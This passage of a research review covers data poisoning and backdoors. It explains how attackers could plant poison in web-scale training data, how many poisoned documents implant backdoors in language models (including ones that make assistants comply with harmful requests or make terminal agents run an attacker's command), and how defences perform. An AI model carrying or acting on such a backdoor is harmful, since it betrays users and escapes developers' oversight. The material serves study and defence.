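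If the victim rejected every input longer than $R$, this would exclude the poisoned example that the theorem requires whenever $n\tau$ is at least 1. That check might not stop the shorter examples that worked in the experiments. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly do not consider whether data cleaning or a human inspector would find the poison, and they do not limit how visible it can be.

The proofs also assume simpler training than most current models receive. The linear results describe the exact minimum of the loss, while the network result describes training in infinitely small steps. Neither covers random flips and crops, convolutional networks or transformers.

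The researchers suggest that attacks may be harder to detect in text and video, because the range of plausible examples is so large that a random direction within it might not look unusual. They did not test this, and the only text data in their experiments were Spambase's word counts.

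## Poisoned documents in the pretraining data of language models

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant with much smaller sets of examples, which developers usually prepare in private.

Anyone who publishes text on the web may contribute to a language model's pretraining data. An attacker who plants poisoned text this way usually can't see what else the developer has collected and doesn't know which model will train on it, so the attack is both black-box and data-constrained. It works only if the text reaches the training data and a small amount of it is enough to implant a backdoor.

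### Getting into the training data

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change some of the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could gain that ability. Many public image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the dataset's makers have collected it, and some addresses are on expired domains that are for sale.

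The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought a few expired domains, served no pictures and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Their other attack targets datasets built from copies of a website made at predictable times, as many copies of Wikipedia are. If someone edits an article just before the copy is made, the edit stays in the dataset even if a volunteer removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text this way, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

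An attacker who buys a domain can change the pictures but not the captions. To test whether this is enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025 percent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model like CLIP on it. The model gave one chosen picture the attacker's label 60 percent of the time. This is a targeted error rather than a backdoor, because no trigger works on other pictures.

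Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied, and six now follow their advice on helping users detect altered files.

Wikipedia is a small part of the text that language models learn from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random web page would reach the training data:

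$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment extracted})\times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

Researchers found comments on 3.4 percent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then inserted their own comments into stored copies of pages, and the software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9 percent of them. Filters for language and quality kept 5.5 percent of the remaining pages. At these rates, about 0.13 percent of the pages an attacker tried would reach the final dataset with the poisoned comment intact (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013), so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000.

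Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but they posted nothing on real websites, and many sites may block automated comments. They also used the filters of only one public dataset. They found that text in online advertisements would not reach the training data.

Some developers use one model to rewrite web text before training another on it. In a further test, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose. An attack's chance of surviving rewriting therefore depends on the kind of text it needs.

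### Poisoned data that developers want

An attacker can also offer data that developers have a reason to use. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and look for training data that raises a model's score. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned data that raises a benchmark score while planting a backdoor. The attacker either publishes a training set or poisons the benchmark itself, which affects a model if developers train it on the benchmark's questions.

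Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, on three tasks under five scenarios. In all 30 combinations, the benchmark score rose and the attack success rate was between 82 and 100 percent. Poisoned data made up 2 to 10 percent of the supplied dataset.

The attack also worked after another model rewrote the poisoned questions and a filter removed the rewritten versions closest to the originals. Triggers that were part of a question's topic or format almost always survived the rewriting, while rare words inserted into the text disappeared.

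The poison itself probably did not raise the scores. In two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, so a clean version of the dataset might have helped just as much. A developer who saw only the improvement would still have a reason to use the poisoned version. The researchers ran each combination once and did not test whether developers would adopt the data.

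### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

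The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They poisoned each dataset with 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and repeated every run three times, which gave 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

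The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained a passage from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without first turning the model into an assistant.

They measured success with perplexity, which is high when each token in a text is hard to predict from the ones before it. For a text of $T$ tokens in which token $t$ had probability $p_t$, it is

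$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big)$$

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Souly and colleagues compared the text each model generated from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. It did not succeed with 100 documents. The number needed for this behaviour is therefore more than 100 and at most 250, but the researchers tested no values in between.

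The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training text this was.

| Model | Training tokens | Share poisoned with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text they had processed in between. This pattern was clearest with 500 poisoned documents. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 to have the same effect on the largest model as 250 had on the smallest.

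Souly and colleagues suggest that more clean text could dilute the poison but larger models learn from fewer examples, so the two effects may offset each other. Dilution appears to be weak, though, because in their other runs changing the amount of clean text made little difference to models of the same size. This is probably because ordinary documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to make the model unlearn what follows it. The one-poison theorems also keep the number of poisoned examples fixed as the dataset grows, but they require a larger example, whereas the poisoned documents in these experiments stayed the same length.

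### Fine-tuning and other behaviours

The researchers next tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original pretraining. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

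The attack also depended somewhat on how the poisoned examples were spread across batches, the groups of training examples that each produce one update to the model's weights. When the researchers packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. This would seldom be a problem for a real attacker, because an outsider's documents would be scattered through a huge dataset and rarely land in the same batch.

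Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public assistant with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples:

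$$\text{ASR}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula predicts a success rate of 61 percent in a dataset of 1,000 and 49 percent in a dataset of 100,000. With 40, the predictions are 85 and 84 percent. Dataset size therefore has some effect when there are few poisoned examples and almost none when there are more, hence the term "near-constant" in the paper's title. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

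Each dataset also contained as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples. These refusals teach the model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present. An attacker who could not rely on the victim to include them would have to add them too, which would double the number of added examples, though the total would still be small.

The results were similar for GPT-3.5, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to its weights. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, mattered more than the dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A black-box attacker doesn't know the learning rate, so they can't work out in advance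 how many poisoned examples they need, even though the number is nearly constant across dataset sizes.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a similar threshold. Its poisoned examples paired harmful requests with a single word of agreement and contained no harmful answers. Success levelled off above about 50 poisoned examples, with little difference between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. After the trigger, the Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 mostly stopped after the word of agreement.

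More recent fine-tuning experiments show that the amount of clean data can matter. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), models learned to answer one named person in German. With 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough to implant this backdoor in Qwen3-8B, but 400 were not. In another test with 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 percent, even with 400,000 clean examples.

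Too little clean data could also prevent the attack. After training on 100,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, Qwen3-8B showed the behaviour at most 4 percent of the time. The idea that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough therefore describes the experiments by Souly and colleagues well, but it does not hold for every mixture of clean and poisoned data.

### What clean training does to the backdoor

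In the main pretraining runs, poisoned documents were scattered through the whole dataset, so the models trained on them until near the end. Souly and colleagues used Pythia to test what happens when training continues without poisoned documents. They trained the model until the attack made it switch to German almost every time, then continued with at least 1,700 updates on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how much it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the earlier batches. They had too few cases to explain the differences.

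In a similar test, the model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data soon corrected these mistakes but weakened the backdoor itself more slowly. Poison early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to discover by accident.

Clean training had a stronger effect during fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean examples afterwards brought Llama's attack success rate close to zero.

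The researchers also imitated the safety training that developers give assistants. Answering in German stood in for harmful behaviour, so they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 to below 30 percent, and the full set reduced it to close to zero on Pythia. The researchers were training the models to do the opposite of the backdoor behaviour, which a developer could do only for behaviours they already want to prevent.

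Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models that had just finished pretraining. However, they state that they did not show such a backdoor surviving realistic post-training, and most people use models that have been post-trained.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data to a finished agent, a model that acts on a computer instead of only writing replies. The agents issue commands in a terminal, and the backdoor makes them issue one chosen by the attacker, which would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine.

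The attacker can add documents that make up at most 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and has no other access. They don't know the model's architecture, its tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), the mixture of clean data, the training details or how the developer will format conversations with the finished agent. The attack is therefore black-box and data-constrained, although the experiments assume that the poisoned documents have already passed any filters and landed at random positions.

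Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned documents: invented conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, and ordinary-looking documents that state the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. They had a language model write both kinds on many topics and in many styles, so that the documents would have only that connection in common.

They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker must place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was a type of ordinary text already found on the target organisation's computers, so a user's own request could set off the backdoor without further action by the attacker.

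The researchers pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained the models in three stages, using only clean data. The first stage trained the models to imitate good answers and commands, the second used pairs of better and worse answers, and the third used terminal tasks that software could check.

### Success by model size and trigger

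Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and had it answer each one 32 times. By their main measure, the attack succeeds on a prompt if the agent issues the attacker's command in at least one of the 32 attempts. They argue that this measure suits deployed agents because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. They also report the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

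The table gives the results after all three stages of post-training, for poison that states the connection as a fact and makes up 0.1 percent of the data. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Ordinary trigger, at least one success in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single attempts | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
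| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of measure. With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent issued the command in about half of its attempts, which is serious but well below 92.7 percent. With the rare trigger, it did so in fewer than one attempt in 50.

Repeated attempts helped less than the single-attempt figures might suggest. If every attempt had the same independent 1.8 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

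$$1-(1-0.018)^{32}\approx 0.44$$

The measured figure was only 10.5 percent, so the successes must have been concentrated on certain prompts or in certain training runs. Repeated attempts would not help much on a prompt where the backdoor hardly ever works.

The average success rate rose with model size for both triggers. All three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so extra data can't explain the increase. However, the rate varied widely between runs of the same model. With the ordinary trigger, it ranged from 24 to 84 percent for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 88 to 97 percent for the largest model.

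Models pretrained without poison never issued the command. After post-training, poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts without the trigger and did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

### Why post-training did not remove it

The backdoor usually became stronger in the first stage of post-training, when the model learned the format of conversations with an agent. The later stages had little effect on it. For the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.0 percent after the first stage, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third. With the rare trigger, the rates were 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent.

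Invented conversations worked much less well than statements of fact. On the largest model, they succeeded on 3.2 percent of prompts with the ordinary trigger and almost none with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that conversations teach the model a way of responding, which clean conversations later overwrite. A document that states a fact may give the model a belief that it can act on in any format and that ordinary post-training does not correct. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by examining the models' internals.

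The models also learned more than the exact text of the ordinary trigger. After the first stage, variants that were absent from the poisoned documents had a success rate of 92.0 percent, compared with 92.2 percent for variants that appeared in them.

By contrast, an experiment by Graf and colleagues suggests that the effect of poisoning persists less in larger models. They added short texts favouring one company over a competitor to the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the texts raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of this effect, but the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

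That experiment had no trigger, so the bias could appear in any answer about the two companies. Ordinary fine-tuning may correct a general tendency more easily than behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The models were also smaller and trained differently, so the two studies do not show whether larger models retain more or less of the behaviour they learn from poisoned documents.

### Count or percentage

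Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison, running each test only once. The table shows some of the results after post-training. A prompt again counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts worked.

| Model | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | rare | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 billion | rare | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
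| 4 billion | rare | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | rare | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | ordinary | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | ordinary | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 percent. This claim is based on the third row, where the agent issued the command on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, or in roughly 22 of 32,000 attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but it is very weak. With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes.

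These results don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant as models and their training data grow. The same 50,000 poisoned documents worked on 20.8 percent of prompts for one model and 0.8 percent for a larger one trained on more clean text. That might mean that the poisoned percentage of the training data matters, but single runs are poor evidence here. Even at a fixed poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the rare trigger varied from 3.8 to 20.0 percent between runs.

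The attack that failed with 250 documents used much shorter documents than Souly and colleagues did, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. The lowest successful poisoning rate, 0.0005 percent of 100 billion tokens, amounts to 500,000 tokens across 2,500 documents, or about 200 tokens each. At that length, 250 documents contain only about 50,000 tokens. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contained 420,000, which is close to the 500,000 in the successful attack. Neither study tested whether the number of documents or the total amount of poisoned text matters more.

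Similar amounts of text therefore had very different effects, but the experiments differed in several other ways too.

| | Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Behaviour | gibberish | an exact command |
| Measure of success | rise in perplexity | command in at least one of 32 attempts |
| Stage tested | end of pretraining | after three stages of post-training |
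| Least poison that had an effect | 420,000 tokens | about 500,000 tokens, with 1.4% success |

Teaching the agent its behaviour unsurprisingly takes more poisoned data than teaching a model to produce gibberish, because the agent has to reproduce a particular command in a format that the poisoned documents never used, while the other model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more examples.

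Souly and colleagues report that their simulated safety training removed most of the backdoor's effect. Hu and colleagues also describe this earlier study as showing nearly the opposite, that backdoors survive post-training. The evidence that a pretraining backdoor can persist in an agent therefore comes from Hu and colleagues' own study, and it is strong only at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent.

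### Models at the frontier

Neither study shows how many documents would backdoor one of today's leading models, which are far larger than those in the experiments and go through much more post-training. Many developers also add a phase focused on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

Both studies suggest that a model's size won't protect it. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because their larger datasets offer more places to insert a fixed number of documents. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested. Both groups extrapolate from models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the agent results cover only three model sizes.

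An attacker would need far more poisoned documents for a larger training set if success depends on their percentage of the data rather than their count. The 0.1 percent that worked well against the 4-billion-parameter agent came to about 500,000 short documents. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a similar number might be enough if the count matters, but the attacker would need about 50 million if the percentage does.

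## How defences perform against these attacks

A defender's options depend on which parts of the system they can access. A company that trains its own model can inspect the data and change the training procedure. Someone who downloads a finished model has its weights and perhaps a few clean images to test it with. A customer of an online service can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

### Defending with the training data

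A defender with the training data can try to find the poisoned examples and undo their influence. Anti-backdoor learning, which Li, Koren and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies on their finding that networks tend to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. The defender trains the network for a while, sets aside the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, and then changes the weights to raise the loss on those images. If most of them carry the trigger, the network should unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class.

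This defence failed against the attack in *Narcissus*, which needs images from only the target class. The defence set aside 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images. When the training set contained 25 poisoned bird pictures, only three of the images set aside were birds, and none of those was poisoned. When it contained 250, ten were birds, and three of those were poisoned. The attack succeeded at least 98 percent of the time in both cases, and benign accuracy fell from just over 89 percent to 83 and 75 percent respectively. Zeng and colleagues found that when the poisoning rate is this low, poisoned images have about the same loss as clean ones.

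A frequency-based filter did much better. Ordinary photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which are gradual changes in brightness or colour. Many triggers add fine noise, which appears as high frequencies, or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The filter checks each image for this noise and does not need the victim's model. It flagged every image that carried the original Narcissus trigger.

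When Zeng and colleagues switched to the smooth version of their trigger, the filter caught only 59 percent of triggered images. However, they measured the smooth trigger's success with 400 poisoned images, 16 times as many as in the main CIFAR-10 test. They did not test whether the attack would still work if the defender deleted the flagged images before training. At the same detection rate, deletion would leave about 164 of the 400.

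### Defending with only the trained model

Neural Cleanse, a widely used defence, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model. For each label, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the model give that label to clean images of other classes. If nine of ten labels require a pattern of about 100 pixels and the tenth requires only six, the tenth is probably the target class. The defender then retrains the model to ignore the reconstructed pattern.

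Neural Cleanse flagged no label when tested against Narcissus. It relies on the trigger covering a small area, but the Narcissus trigger covers the whole image. The patterns Neural Cleanse reconstructed for other labels also covered the whole image, so the target label did not stand out.

In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean images through the model and removes neurons that rarely respond to them, because these may serve only the backdoor. The defender then trains the remaining network a little further on clean data. Against Narcissus, the attack success rate was 97 percent before fine-pruning and between 91 and 97 percent after it, depending on the settings. Higher learning rates ruined the model. Zeng and colleagues suspect that their trigger activates the same neurons as real pictures of the target class, which would prevent pruning from separating the two.

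I-BAU repeatedly reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Its developers report that one round removes most backdoors that work on every class. The Narcissus backdoor still worked to some extent after 100 rounds, and the results fluctuated. The reconstructed patterns began to resemble real objects, which suggests that the defence was erasing useful features before it had erased the trigger.

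The tests on the CLIP-based attacks are much more limited. Li, Sun and colleagues call them preliminary and present the results only in charts. They tried fine-pruning with 50 clean images, Neural Cleanse with 1,500, and a method that retrains the model's features with 1,000 to 2,500. They conclude that their attacks withstood all three defences better than the patch and the blended photograph did.

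All these tests used number-constrained attacks on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 2 percent. They did not cover attackers who have images from only one class or from another source. The three defences also work on a finished model, although the victim in the paper collects the training data and could inspect it. A frequency filter would be an obvious defence to test, since the CLIP triggers add small changes across the whole image.

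### Defending with only the model's outputs

*Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a model for backdoors through queries alone. The method relies on backdoored models being harder to adapt to a new task than clean ones. Because a trigger can push an input from any class into the target class, the target's region in the model's internal representation borders all the others. Clean models have no such region, so their classes are easier to match with those of the new task.

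The defender trains 20 small stand-ins for the suspicious model on a few clean images from the same kind of task, and backdoors ten of them. The defender then takes an unrelated set of images, shrinks each one and surrounds it with an adjustable border. For each stand-in, the defender tunes the border so that the stand-in classifies these images as accurately as possible. The defender also tunes a border for the suspicious model, but has to do so by trial and error because its gradients are unavailable.

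The defender then collects each stand-in's probabilities for a sample of these pictures and uses them to train a second classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Finally, the defender applies this classifier to the suspect model's answers.

Huang and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across eight attacks, their method averaged 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on traffic signs. The frequency-based detector, the best of the ten alternatives, averaged 0.96 and 0.95.

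The method worked less well under some other conditions. It scored only 0.61 for a blended trigger at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, although it detected a BadNets patch perfectly at 0.2 percent. Its scores for two clean-label attacks ranged from 0.78 to 1.00. It is also weak against backdoors that send each class to a different wrong label. The main comparison did not include Narcissus or the CLIP-based attacks. The method also needs the service to return probabilities for every class, which many services do not.

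A positive result means only that the model has a backdoor. A customer who must keep using the model could screen individual inputs, but this works badly on clean models. Two existing methods scored about 0.8 on a model with a BadNets backdoor and about 0.5 on a clean one. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model for a backdoor before screening inputs.

### What 183 papers tested

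Each of these results comes from a few datasets and networks. Abad and colleagues examined how far such evidence can be trusted. They surveyed 183 papers on defences published between 2018 and 2025, nearly all at nine leading AI and security conferences, and then ran more than 3,000 experiments.

Nearly 60 percent of the defences work on a finished model, and about a third change how the model is trained. More than 73 percent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20 percent were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs. The five attacks researchers used most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

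Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences, though parts of the paper say 15, on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and a transformer. The five attacks were the BadNets patch, the blended trigger, WaNet (which slightly warps the image), a universal adversarial perturbation and Narcissus. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5 to 20 percent.

The table gives average results for five of the defences at a poisoning rate of 5 percent.

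| Defence | How it works | CIFAR-100, benign accuracy | CIFAR-100, attack success | ImageNet-1K, benign accuracy | ImageNet-1K, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | retrains the model on clean data, then uses the result as a teacher | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| PDB | plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | 62.2% | 22.0% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | lures the backdoor into one part of the model, then replaces it | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
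| I-BAU | reconstructs and unlearns triggers | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Metasift | searches the data for a clean subset | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

A defence's ranking on one dataset was a poor predictor of its ranking on the other. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100 but ruined the model on ImageNet-1K. The attack success rate there was 50 percent, probably because the model gave every image the same label and that label was the target in half of the runs. Metasift was nearly useless on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, where it succeeded with all four architectures.

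The defences' performance also depended on the model's architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced the average attack success rate to about 7 percent on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51 percent on the transformer. On MNIST, many defences preserved the accuracy of the convolutional networks but not that of the transformer.

Some defences greatly reduced accuracy even when there was no attack. Ordinary networks classified between 72 and 91 percent of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. The average accuracy of unpoisoned networks was 40 percent after I-BAU and 13 percent after Metasift. A defender who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned would risk this loss whenever they used either defence.

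Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings without tuning them for the new datasets, so the results may understate what a skilled defender could achieve. Some defences also need clean images or control of training, so a higher-scoring defence is not always the better choice for a particular defender.

### Narcissus in the review

The review also repeated the Narcissus attack without a defence. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 61 to 84 percent of the time on the convolutional networks and 47 percent on the transformer. It succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on MNIST and ImageNet-1K, so defences had almost no successful attacks to prevent on those datasets.

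Each ImageNet-1K class holds only about 0.1 percent of the images, so poisoning a whole class would still fall well below the review's minimum poisoning rate of 0.5 percent. That could explain the failure on ImageNet-1K, though Zeng and colleagues needed to poison only 0.05 percent of Tiny-ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100, a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent covers half the target class, far more than in the original tests. Even so, most defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. Trap and Replace was a partial compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22 percent and a benign accuracy of about 53 percent. Neural Cleanse and two other detectors usually recognised models with the BadNets patch, but they missed Narcissus whenever the attack had worked.

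### Attackers that evaluations leave out

Abad and colleagues found that most evaluations use visible triggers and false labels. Only 9 of the 183 papers they surveyed measured how well an attack was hidden. They write in their introduction that researchers almost never test attackers who know about the defence, but they found that 58 percent of the papers did.

Only about 5 percent of the papers tested a poisoning rate as low as 0.5 percent, which is 250 images in CIFAR-10. Narcissus used 25 images, feature coverage used 20 and Eminence used five, so even the review's own experiments do not cover the small amounts of poison that recent attacks require.

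The review recorded whether attackers knew the defence, but it does not list how much training data they could read among the details it recorded. An evaluation that follows the review's recommendations may therefore not show whether a defence works better against an attacker who has data from only one class. The recommendations are more useful for judging whether a defence is robust across datasets, networks and kinds of trigger.

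### Trapping the backdoor in a decoy

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a defence that meets some of these recommendations. It gives the backdoor an easier place to form and then deletes it. The defender controls the training but needs no clean images and need not know whether the data are poisoned.

Before training, the defender adds a shallow branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, alongside the main network. The branch has too few layers to learn complicated objects well, but it can quickly learn a simple trigger. During training, the model's prediction $P$ combines the main network's prediction $P_o$ with the branch's prediction $P_h$:

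$$P=w_oP_o+w_hP_h,\qquad w_o=\frac{E_o}{E_o+E_h},\qquad w_h=\frac{E_h}{E_o+E_h}$$

Here $E_o$ and $E_h$ are the entropies of the two predictions, which are higher when a prediction is less certain. If the main network's entropy is 1.2 and the branch's is 0.3, the main network gets a weight of 0.8, so it can still learn easy clean images that the branch learned first.

It could also let the main network learn the trigger. After the first pass through the data, the defender therefore adds loss terms that push the branch and the main network towards different features and predictions. Other terms keep the branch learning in the same direction as before and steer the main network away from that direction. In a test with five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 91 percent without these terms and 0.5 percent with all of them. After training, the defender deletes the branch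 and keeps the main network.

Zhu and colleagues tested a defence against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The defence cut the average attack success rate from 94.5 to 0.4 percent, while benign accuracy fell from 94.5 to 93.4 percent. On unpoisoned data, it reduced a smaller network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training that network took about 27 percent longer with the defence.

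The decoy reduced the success rate of the Narcissus attack on the ResNet-18 from 99.4 to 0.3 percent. Eight of the ten other defences left it between 16 and 92 percent. The other two, PDB and ESTI, reduced it to 1.9 and 0 percent respectively, but benign accuracy was lower than with the decoy.

The Narcissus test apparently used 500 poisoned images, or 10 percent of the target class, compared with 25 in the original attack. The decoy relies on the network learning the trigger quickly, and anti-backdoor learning failed on smaller amounts of poison because the network did not learn the poisoned images faster than the clean ones. Zhu and colleagues tested poisoning rates down to 1 percent and found that the decoy still worked in most cases, but they did not test 25 images among 50,000.

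Whether the defence works can also depend on the size of the branch. On CIFAR-10, the standard branch reduced WaNet's success rate to 1.3 percent, but a smaller or larger one left it above 80 percent. A defender who doesn't know the attack could not check which size is right, although the researchers provide a rule for choosing it from the main network's architecture.

The tests on ImageNet-1K covered only BadNets attacks on transformers that others had pretrained on clean data. These networks had learned the clean classes before they were trained on any poisoned data, which should make the backdoor easier to separate. The result therefore doesn't show that the defence would work when training on ImageNet-1K from scratch.

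### An attacker who knows about the decoy

Zhu and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. This attacker had the full clean dataset and knew the victim's architecture, but could not interfere with training after releasing the poisoned data. The attacker used three methods to optimise a separate trigger for each poisoned image on a substitute model.

| What the attacker tried | Attack success without the defence | With the defence |
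|---|---|---|
| Keep predictions on poisoned images uncertain, so that the network learns them slowly | 99.99% | 0% |
| Stop the branch from learning the trigger | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| Make the features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones | 80.84% | 1.90% |

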